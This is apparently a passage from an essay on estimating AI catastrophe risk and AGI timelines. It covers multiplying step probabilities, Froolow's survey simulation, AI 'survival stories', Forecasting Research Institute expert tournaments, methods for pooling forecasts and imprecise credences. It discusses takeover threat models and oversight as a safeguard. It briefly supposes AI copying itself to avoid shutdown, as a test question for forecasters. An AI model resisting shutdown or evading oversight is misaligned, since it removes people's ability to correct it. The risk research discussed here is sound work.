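| one | 3/8 | 0.9% |
| two | 3/8 | 8.1% |
| all three | 1/8 | 72.9% |

The mean probability is 12.5%, but in half the cases the probability is 0.9% or less. One unlikely step makes the whole scenario unlikely, and likely steps elsewhere cannot make up for it, because even a certain step only multiplies the rest by one.

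Now suppose the probabilities of the three steps rise and fall together, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control. Then only the top and bottom rows of the table can occur, each half the time, and the mean is 36.5%. The probability of the scenario has nearly tripled, even though the probabilities for each step taken alone are the same as before.

### Froolow's simulation

Froolow, a health economist, argued that people who estimate the risk from AI had overlooked this kind of uncertainty. He wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if AGI is invented, and said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans.

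He surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, of whom 14 described themselves as experts to some degree. He based his questions on Carlsmith's premises, but told respondents to assume that AGI had been invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

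He then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together. A single run might therefore combine an optimist's view of one step with a pessimist's view of the next. He repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same technique to explain why we see no alien civilisations even though the average estimate suggests there should be many.

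Froolow treated each of the 5,000 results as a world we might be living in. About 51% of these worlds had a risk below 3%, so he concluded that we more likely than not live in one of them. About 5% had a risk of at least 50%. His headline estimate was 1.6%.

Froolow also asked survey respondents for the overall risk directly, which provides a small test of the multiple stage fallacy. The average direct answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting up the scenario lowered the estimates, but by much less than the critics' complaint might suggest.

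### What the 1.6% leaves out

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulated worlds, whose ordinary mean probability is about 9.6%. To calculate it, Froolow turned each result into odds, multiplied all the odds together, took the 5,000th root (approximately, because his computer could not calculate it exactly) and converted the answer back to a probability. In the three-step example, this procedure gives 3.2% instead of 12.5%.

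Someone who has to act on the estimate needs the mean. Imagine 800 towns whose flood risks follow the table, so that 100 have a risk of 0.1%, 300 have 0.9%, 300 have 8.1% and 100 have 72.9%. An insurer who can't tell which town is which should expect about 100 floods, or 12.5%. If she based her premiums on the 3.2%, she would plan for about 26 floods and go bankrupt. Froolow answered this objection by saying that either average could be defended, and that his real subject was the spread of possible risks.

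When the steps vary independently, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so his further claim that people who ignore uncertainty about the steps overestimate the risk doesn't follow. In the example each step averages 50%, so the mean risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is what a forecaster would get by ignoring the uncertainty. The 18.7% is higher than 9.6% mostly because Froolow had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each question, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%.

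The independence is doubtful, since a person who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. When a reader suggested multiplying each respondent's own answers instead of mixing them, Froolow found that the mean rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3%. Some respondents had skipped questions, which may explain a little of the difference. Which version is better depends on why people's answers are correlated. Mixing the answers removes a bias if some respondents are just gloomy, but it removes a real dependence between the steps if they share a cause, such as how hard AI is to control. Froolow thought his conclusion would hold under correlations of the size he found, though he called the method very brittle when inputs are correlated.

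Froolow's claim that the risk is probably below 3% is also fragile. The risk was below 3% in 51% of his simulated worlds, but that share was only 35–40% in two of his own checks, one using only the experts' estimates and the other using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The argument also depends on treating disagreement among 42 forum readers as a measure of how the true risk might vary, which Froolow considered its weakest part.

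His advice about research is sounder. In the three-step example, learning that one step has a true probability of 10% would cut the mean from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it is 90% would raise it to 22.5%. A forecaster who can investigate only one step should choose the one that could change the mean most. In Froolow's survey, that step was whether people could stop an AI that had already begun to gain power. Experts and other respondents also disagreed most about this step.

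### Changing the form of the model

All these calculations assume a sequence of steps that must all happen, which may be the wrong structure. Froolow pointed out, for example, that his model includes only one AGI. If companies built ten, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%.

In a follow-up essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow tested a different change. He kept the survey's average probabilities but turned the chain into a model in which the outcome depended on which of three events came first: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic, or a solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A computer drew the dates of the AI catastrophe and the solution from the survey answers, and Froolow took the risk of unrelated disasters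 from published estimates. The risk from out-of-control AI, assuming that AGI is invented by 2070, fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The respondents' median dates would not have revealed this reduction, because they were between 2054 and 2057 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, just too late. But the individual dates varied widely, and in many of the simulations the solution came first. Part of the reduction is not reassuring, because it comes from simulations in which an unrelated disaster happened first. Froolow also assumed that once someone solves alignment, the risk drops to zero everywhere, though he acknowledged that a solution might come in stages. The follow-up shows that a modest change in the model's form can matter about as much as a large change in one of its inputs, but other changes, such as allowing for more than one AGI, would raise the estimated risk.

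### Starting from survival

A forecaster can also start by assuming that AI will destroy humanity and look for what might prevent it. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can be false in two ways.

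| Survival story | What saves humanity |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research that would make it so |
| Alignment | AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity |

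*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a commentary on the article, points out that this reverses the usual procedure, in which forecasters assume survival and ask what might end it. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and his co-authors consider alignment failures over thousands of years, a much longer period than Carlsmith's.

Destruction requires all four layers of protection to fail, so its probability is again a product:

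P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three).

Someone who knows nothing about the four layers might apply the principle of indifference and give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which puts the probability of destruction at 6.25%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even complete ignorance should lead to a higher figure, because the layers overlap. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, but this only works if that AI is aligned, so it fails if alignment has failed. Grossi therefore splits the 50% chance of successful oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Once alignment has failed, only the 25% from the second group remains, and the probability of destruction rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ×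 0.75, or 9.4%. (He describes this as an increase of about a third, but it is an increase of a half.) If a third of oversight methods depend on aligned AI and another third on a ban on research, the figure becomes 10.4%.

Grossi is right that the layers overlap, but the exact figures are hard to defend. He assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight, so this kind of oversight should be at least as likely as alignment, which has a 50% chance, but his equal split gives it only 25%. One could also argue that the original 50% was already meant to be the chance of oversight after alignment has failed, which would leave nothing to subtract.

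His other example of dependence works without an equal split. Suppose an accident leads governments to restrict AI research and funding dries up, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then understand it less well, and find it harder to oversee, than if research had continued. A failed ban can therefore leave humanity worse off than no ban. The formula can include this only if the forecaster, when estimating the probability of oversight, considers that people may have tried a ban and how the attempt would have affected their research.

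### What is missing from the list

With Carlsmith's premises, any future outside the chain counts as safe, so a missing route to catastrophe makes the risk estimate too low. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimate too high, because any future outside the list of stories counts as destruction. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung considers this the main weakness of the survival approach. His example is a world where many superhuman AI systems keep becoming more powerful. Neither kind of plateau has occurred in that world, and some versions of it may not fit the other stories either, yet humanity might survive.

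Grossi shows that adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of does little to settle the probability of destruction. If the new layer has a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, it falls to 0.39%. Together with the adjustments for overlap, equal treatment of unknowns has produced estimates from 0.39% to 10.4%, a range of more than 25-fold, without any new information about AI. Grossi concludes that the unknown stories cannot sensibly be given a probability, or even a range of probabilities. That seems too strong for someone who has to make a decision, but the argument is a good reason not to treat 6.25% as a neutral starting point.

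The two kinds of error can still be used together to bound an event's probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a set of steps gives a lower bound if those steps would be enough to bring about the event but are not the only way it could happen. The result is an upper bound if the event requires every one of the steps and might need others too.

The forecaster who gave transformative AI by 2036 a 40% chance considered only one sufficient route, through long software tasks, so her 40% is a lower bound. To get an upper bound, she can list what any route would need. She might give a 90% chance that no war or ban stops the research, an 85% chance that there are enough chips and electricity if the research continues, and a 70% chance that AI becomes good enough at scientific work outside software if both of those conditions are met. The product is about 54%, so her answer should lie between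 40% and 54%. If the product had been below 40%, she would have known that at least one of her probabilities was wrong.

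## Asking experts and combining their answers

The bounds of 40% and 54% rest on one forecaster's judgement, and someone else would put different numbers on the same steps. One remedy is to ask many people and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has done this for AI several times.

### A tournament that changed few minds

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 170 participants and 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Half the participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or long-run risk in general.

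Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate groups to discuss and revise their forecasts, and later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

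| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI (AI experts only in the first column) | 3% | 0.38% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when decades will pass before a result could embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

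Some participants offer a more mundane explanation. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalls waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Past accuracy doesn't settle whom to believe, since the two groups did about equally well on 38 short-term questions that the Institute has since scored.

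### What 22 people disagreed about

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller group and more time. It recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results.

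At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of this disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI will outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045.

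The concerned participants thought that AI would far exceed human abilities sooner than the sceptics did, that it would more often develop goals that could lead to extinction, and that society would respond less well. Some sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. These disagreements stemmed from a dispute about which reference class to use. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

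Participants also searched for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation will find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a gap of 22.7. The groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

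The 250-fold gap is therefore a smaller problem for the question about 2036 than it appears. Most of it comes from disagreement about what powerful AI would do to people, and the two groups could still give similar dates for AI that doubles the pace of science.

### The 2026 panel and its 40%

The institute asks experts about dates directly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys. In the April and May 2026 survey, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

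In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Asked to assume that this happens, the median expert gave a date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the 50% applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century, so it has to be multiplied by the chance of being in one of them:

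P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The panel published no figure for 2036. Spreading the 20% evenly from the survey date to the end of 2039 gives about a 16% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The panel's own figure would probably be somewhat lower, since few experts would think AGI as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2039.

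The 40% is only approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 50% and 95%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 80%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 16%, 25% and 76%, with a median of 25%. Pairing the same numbers differently (80% with 80%, 50% with 20%, 95% with 50%) would give a median of 47.5%. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

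The type of average matters too. In the same wave, experts gave a mean probability of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match that of agriculture. This is surprisingly high compared with the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which comes from medians. The difference may arise partly because a few very high answers can pull up a mean but not a median. Many experts may also think AI could have that impact without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

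A median date also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Across the panel's earlier questions, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Finally, the question is about what the panel will agree on, and the panel may not agree until years after the technology arrives. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to similar wording because it asked people to predict other people's judgements. According to comments beneath the piece, the institute then revised its account of the "rapid" scenario.

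### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest way to combine the 0.1% and the 25% is to average them, which gives 12.6%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which gave Froolow his 1.6%. A probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the combined odds are

√(1/999 × 1/3) = 1/54.7,

or a probability of 1.8%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, makes the clearest case for the plain average. If one of two experts is right and nobody can tell which, the chance of catastrophe is halfway between their answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean is exactly right in other situations, such as when both reports repeat the same evidence, which should count only once.

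Both averages go wrong when people bring separate evidence. Suppose two experts start at 50%, investigate independently and both end at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against the claim. Together that makes 9 to 1, so the combined probability is 10%, lower than either expert's. If they had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. Any average gives 25% in both cases. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) sets out the general rule for independent evidence, which for two people with the same prior comes to

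combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) ÷ prior odds.

With a shared prior of 1%, the 0.1% and the 25% combine to 3.2%. With a prior of 10%, they combine to 0.3%.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, show that the geometric mean can be too cautious when people have separate evidence. Suppose one person sees a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they pool their beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically, the result is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This pooled belief is centred in the right place, but it should be more confident, because the two have seen 200 tosses between them. This excess caution is one reason some forecasters "extremise", or push the pooled probability further from 50%.

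### Sevilla and Ord

Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it fits Bayes' rule. Suppose both people learn something that is ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming. Both sets of odds rise tenfold, and so does their geometric mean, so the answer is 15% whether they pool before the news or after it. With plain averages, pooling first gives 59% and pooling afterwards gives 39%. (The two agree again if the person who had thought the news likelier gets more weight afterwards, about three-quarters of the total.)

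Sevilla also reports that in a study with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean beat both the plain average and the median. It narrowly beat them again on about 850 Metaculus questions, although giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the averaging method.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a good score is not always the goal. Suppose one option is certain to yield 10 and another might yield 500. One expert puts the chance of getting the 500 at 10%, and the other puts it at 0.1%. The plain average of about 5% makes the gamble worth 25, while the geometric mean of about 1% makes it worth only 5. If the second expert said one in a billion, the geometric mean would fall to about one in 95,000, and one overconfident person would have led the group to reject a good bet. Sevilla sees the same sensitivity as a strength. If the second expert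 has inside information, it should matter whether she says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but the plain average is about 5% either way.

By the end, Sevilla and Ord were closer to agreement. Sevilla accepts the plain average for forecasts that rest on incompatible assumptions, such as when one assumes transformative AI will grow out of today's language models and another that it will come from simulated brains. Ord added an example to show that no rule can combine forecasts correctly from the numbers alone. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king. The first two look at their own cards, and both say there is a 50% chance that the third player has the highest. This means neither of them holds the king, so the third player must have it.

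The participants in the adversarial collaboration had read much of the same material but still started from different views of the world. If only one of those views can be roughly right, the plain average, 12.6%, is the better summary for someone who has to act. But it weights the two views equally only because the institute recruited 11 people for each.

### Whether pooling helps with AI

Part of the case for averaging forecasts is arithmetic. If two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 30% and it doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The squared error of their average forecast, 20%, is 0.04. By this measure, the average forecast is never worse than the individual forecasts are on average, and it is better whenever they differ.

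Pooling forecasts has also worked well in practice. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) notes that prediction markets are often highly accurate and that groups of language models have sometimes matched superforecasters. On the resolved questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the median forecast was more accurate than the mean, slightly so for superforecasters and much more so for the general public, whose answers probably included more outliers.

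But pooling removes only the errors that people don't share. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the average of n experts is as good as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the tournament's 80 experts would be worth about two. The 0.5 is invented, but people who forecast AI do read the same benchmark results and the same few models, and none of them has seen AI take over research. If the METR curve misleads one of them, it probably misleads most.

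The choice of participants can matter as much as the pooling rule. The next table again combines the 0.1% and 25% estimates, but with different shares of sceptics.

| Share of sceptics | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| three-quarters | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| half | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| one-quarter | 18.8% | 7.2% |

About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Open Philanthropy funded the adversarial collaboration, and its staff and others in the movement suggested the participants who were concerned about AI.

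A broader sample of experts would not necessarily be better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. If learning the arguments makes people worry, the well-informed should get more weight. But people who already worry may be more likely to learn the arguments, in which case their knowledge is mainly a sign of their earlier worry.

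Forecasters may also copy each other. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists published estimates of the risk from AI that range from 0% to almost 100%, with several heads of AI companies at 10–25%. It also reports that in March 2026 Metaculus users gave human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 a mean probability of 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. That matches the 3% from the tournament's AI experts, but the match is weak confirmation because many Metaculus users will have seen the tournament's figure. If everyone moved halfway towards a published median, the median would stay the same but the spread of opinion would halve, which would look like a consensus forming.

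The format in which people must answer can sway those with no firm view. When the institute surveyed the public, respondents who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Nobody has tested whether the tournament's participants are as susceptible, but an employee of the institute thought they were less so, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

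Most of these problems are worst for tiny probabilities, and forecasts for 2036 are usually not tiny. Suppose two people using the same definition put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 15% and 55%. These are roughly the figures from the panel and Alexander, though their definitions differ. The plain average is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 32%, so the choice Sevilla and Ord disagree about changes the result by three points. But asking three people who say 15% for every one who says 55% lowers the average to 25%, and reversing the proportions raises it to 45%.

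## Choosing between one number, a range and no number

The two people who put transformative AI by 2036 at 15% and 55% could report both figures as a range instead of arguing about averages. One person can also hold a range if nothing she knows favours 20% over 30%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, a belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of one number. They disagree about whether a rational person can have one and how she should act on it.

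### What a single number is good for

Suppose a government can spend $30 million now on preparations that would save it $100 million if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036, and would be useless otherwise. The spending pays off on average if the probability of arrival by then is above 30%. An official who insists that nobody can put a number on that probability still has to decide whether to spend the money, and in deciding she acts as though she knew whether it is above 30%.

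Credences are usually defined in terms of betting. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it at 40 cents, her credence in the claim is 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces this "betting interpretation" to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It fits claims about AI a little awkwardly, because a dollar might buy far more after transformative AI than before, or hardly matter at all. The price at which she would trade the ticket would then depend on what she expects money to be worth as well as on her credence.

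A single number is also easy to update with Bayes' rule. A forecaster who worries that readers will take it too seriously can tell them how far she expects it to move when new evidence arrives (its resilience).

Ranges are also harder to score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true probability. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2016) relies on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Suppose a judge uses squared error. If the judge scores whichever end of the range is closer to the outcome, everyone should report 0% to 100%, which always gets an error of zero. If the judge scores the end further from the outcome, a forecaster never does worse by reporting a single number from inside her range. In both cases she has no reason to report her actual range. The theorem is especially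 awkward for the philosopher James Joyce, who defends ranges but also thinks credences are rational because of how close they come to the truth.

### When the evidence doesn't pick a number

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against ranges but contains one of the best examples in their favour. In it, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to exploit, so 18%, 54% and 91% seem equally arbitrary as probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% is a tempting answer. John Maynard Keynes similarly thought there was "no scientific basis" for calculating any probability for the price of copper in twenty years' time or the obsolescence of a new invention.

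Joyce thinks the spread of a person's credence should match her evidence. Her credence in heads should be 50% for a fair coin, but the whole range from 0% to 100% for a bent coin whose bias is unknown. Someone with precise credences gives 50% for both coins, though she can add that the 50% for the fair coin is more resilient. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that resilience doesn't explain why she might reasonably prefer to bet on the fair coin.

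Many people prefer known odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. When people can win a prize by naming the colour of the next marble, many would rather bet on red than on blue. When they can name two colours, the same people would rather have blue and yellow than red and yellow. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first makes sense only if red is likelier than blue, and the second only if the reverse is true. Using ranges removes the contradiction. Red has a probability of exactly one third, blue has anything from zero to two thirds, and people are avoiding the bets with unknown odds. However, some later experiments found this pattern less often than expected, and some economists explain it by people's suspicion that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

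A range also helps when the same ignorance can be described in two ways. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 2 to 10 months. If she spreads her credence evenly over those doubling times, there is a 50% chance that the true one is under six months. But she could equally spread it evenly over the number of doublings a year, which is between 1.2 and 6, and then the chance is 83%. With an imprecise credence, she can include both distributions instead of choosing one.

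Combining precise probabilities can produce a range. A forecaster might give an 80% chance that there will be enough chips for AI research until 2036, and a 70% chance that AI will become good at scientific work by then, but have no idea how the two are related. The chance of both is then between 50% and 70%. To get a single figure, she has to make an assumption about how they are related, such as that they are independent, which gives 56%.

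### DiGiovanni and AI 2027

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on making decisions when many consequences are unforeseen, argued for ranges in an online exchange with one of the people behind AI 2027's timelines model. If a modeller is unsure whether an input should have a median of 40 or 50, and she finds no reason to prefer either or can't weigh the reasons on each side, DiGiovanni would keep both numbers and everything in between. He thinks the evidence leaves fine choices like this one open, but he doesn't think all dates are equally defensible. If he had to choose between 2030 and 2060 as the median for AGI, he would trust his impression that progress is too fast for 2060.

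DiGiovanni's objection differs from the complaint that forecasters are overconfident. A forecaster might give a very wide 80% interval, from 2029 to 2070, and still give 2041 as her median. DiGiovanni objects to her giving a single median. He would have her report a set of distributions with different medians, and he thinks the set should get larger as the event becomes less like anything people have forecast before.

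The modeller agreed that nobody can determine the inputs precisely, but thought the model was still useful because it showed the reasoning behind the forecast. DiGiovanni answered that a range would show that reasoning better. Another participant pointed out that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual events. DiGiovanni replied that this shows forecasters can be precise to some degree in some fields, and that people who forecast AGI get very little feedback to improve their intuitions with.

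He seems to be right about inputs such as the time horizon AI needs before it can automate research, for which even AI 2027's forecasters gave very different estimates. But a range needs arbitrary choices too. Someone who reports 15% to 55% has to explain why 16% is reasonable and 14% isn't, so she has two poorly supported numbers instead of one. Some philosophers would let the ends of the range be vague, which is probably closer to how people think but harder to calculate with.

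A range may also reflect the forecaster's limits rather than the evidence's. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited time and brainpower needn't work out what it is. If she is right, a forecaster can reasonably give a range, but more thought should narrow it even without new evidence.

### Ranges that never narrow, and ranges that widen

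A person who gives no number has, in effect, a range from 0% to 100%. The table shows how several starting credences change when someone finds evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and then a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength.

| Credence at the start | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 98.5% |
| 15% to 55% | 64% to 92% | 95% to 99% |
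| 1% to 99% | 9% to 99.9% | 50% to 99.99% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The bottom row would stay the same after a thousand findings. Leaving out exactly 0% and 100% doesn't help, because however strong the evidence, the set still contains probabilities that started so low that they have hardly moved. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probabilities, wasn't troubled by this. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn, and that starting close to it works well enough. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would drop from the set any probabilities that made the evidence look extremely unlikely, though nobody has settled how to do this. For AI, Walley's answer is probably enough. People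 know that seventy years of research haven't produced AGI and that current systems can do a week's work on some tasks, so they have reasons to exclude both ends of the range. Walley's answer is less helpful to someone like theviolethour's poker player, who doesn't yet know what game she is playing.

Learning can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. He then paints over the coin's markings, so you can see only the statements, and tosses it. Before you look, your credence in heads is 50%. If you see the claim face up, you know the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your credence in heads must then equal your credence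 in the claim, which is anything from 0% to 100%. You end up with the same range if the denial lands face up, so you know before looking that your credence in heads will widen from exactly 50% to the full range.

We can understand this by picturing an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each have a precise one. All the members start at 50% for heads. Each reasons correctly, but because they disagree about the claim, they draw different conclusions about heads when they see the coin.

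Something similar can happen with evidence about AI. Suppose all the committee's members put transformative AI by 2036 at 30%, and then a leading company stops hiring researchers. Some members think this is twice as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't, because AI would be replacing staff. Others think it is half as likely, because the company must be running out of money. The committee's credence goes from exactly 30% to a range of 18% to 46%. A single forecaster who can't decide between those explanations might well feel less sure than before, so widening can be reasonable. But the width of a range is a poor measure of how much evidence someone has, because new evidence can widen it.

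### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection to imprecise credences is about action. He imagines offering someone two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She knows from the start that she will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and doesn't change her opinion about the rain in between.

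| Probability of rain | Average result of A | Average result of B | Result of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Taking both bets gives her $5 whatever the weather. If she has a single probability, she should accept A when it is below 60% and B when it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. But suppose her credence is a range from 10% to 80%. She should refuse A at probabilities above 60% and B at probabilities below 40%, and her range includes both, so it seems reasonable for her to refuse both bets. She then gets nothing when she could have had a certain $5, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

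He then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but preserves the point of having a range. One rule would have her act on the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then accept both bets, but a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to her, and she adopted a range because her evidence didn't support anything so exact. Another rule would narrow her range to 60% to 80% once she refused A, which would lead her to accept B. By the same logic, someone who decides to wear a rain poncho should become more confident that it will rain, although her choice of clothes isn't evidence about the weather.

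Another option is that Sally must accept Bet B because she has already refused Bet A, either to keep to a plan or to avoid an irrational sequence of choices. Elga compares a situation in which she has just refused A with one in which nobody ever offered it to her. She cares only about money, and she could win or lose the same amounts on B in both situations. He concludes that if she may refuse B in one situation, she may refuse it in the other.

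### The replies to Elga

Some defenders of ranges accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi, one of the earliest, thought this followed from having no settled view about the probability, and that it would be too rigid to make people choose as if they held the same probability each time. Refusing both is easier to excuse in everyday life, where people rarely know what offer is coming next and so can't see that they are giving up a sure gain. In Elga's example they do know, which makes Levi's position harder to accept.

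Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga hasn't made his case against ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich have pointed out that some rules for acting on a range forbid refusing both bets. One such rule is maximin expected utility. A person works out each option's average result under every probability in her range, then picks the option whose worst average is best.

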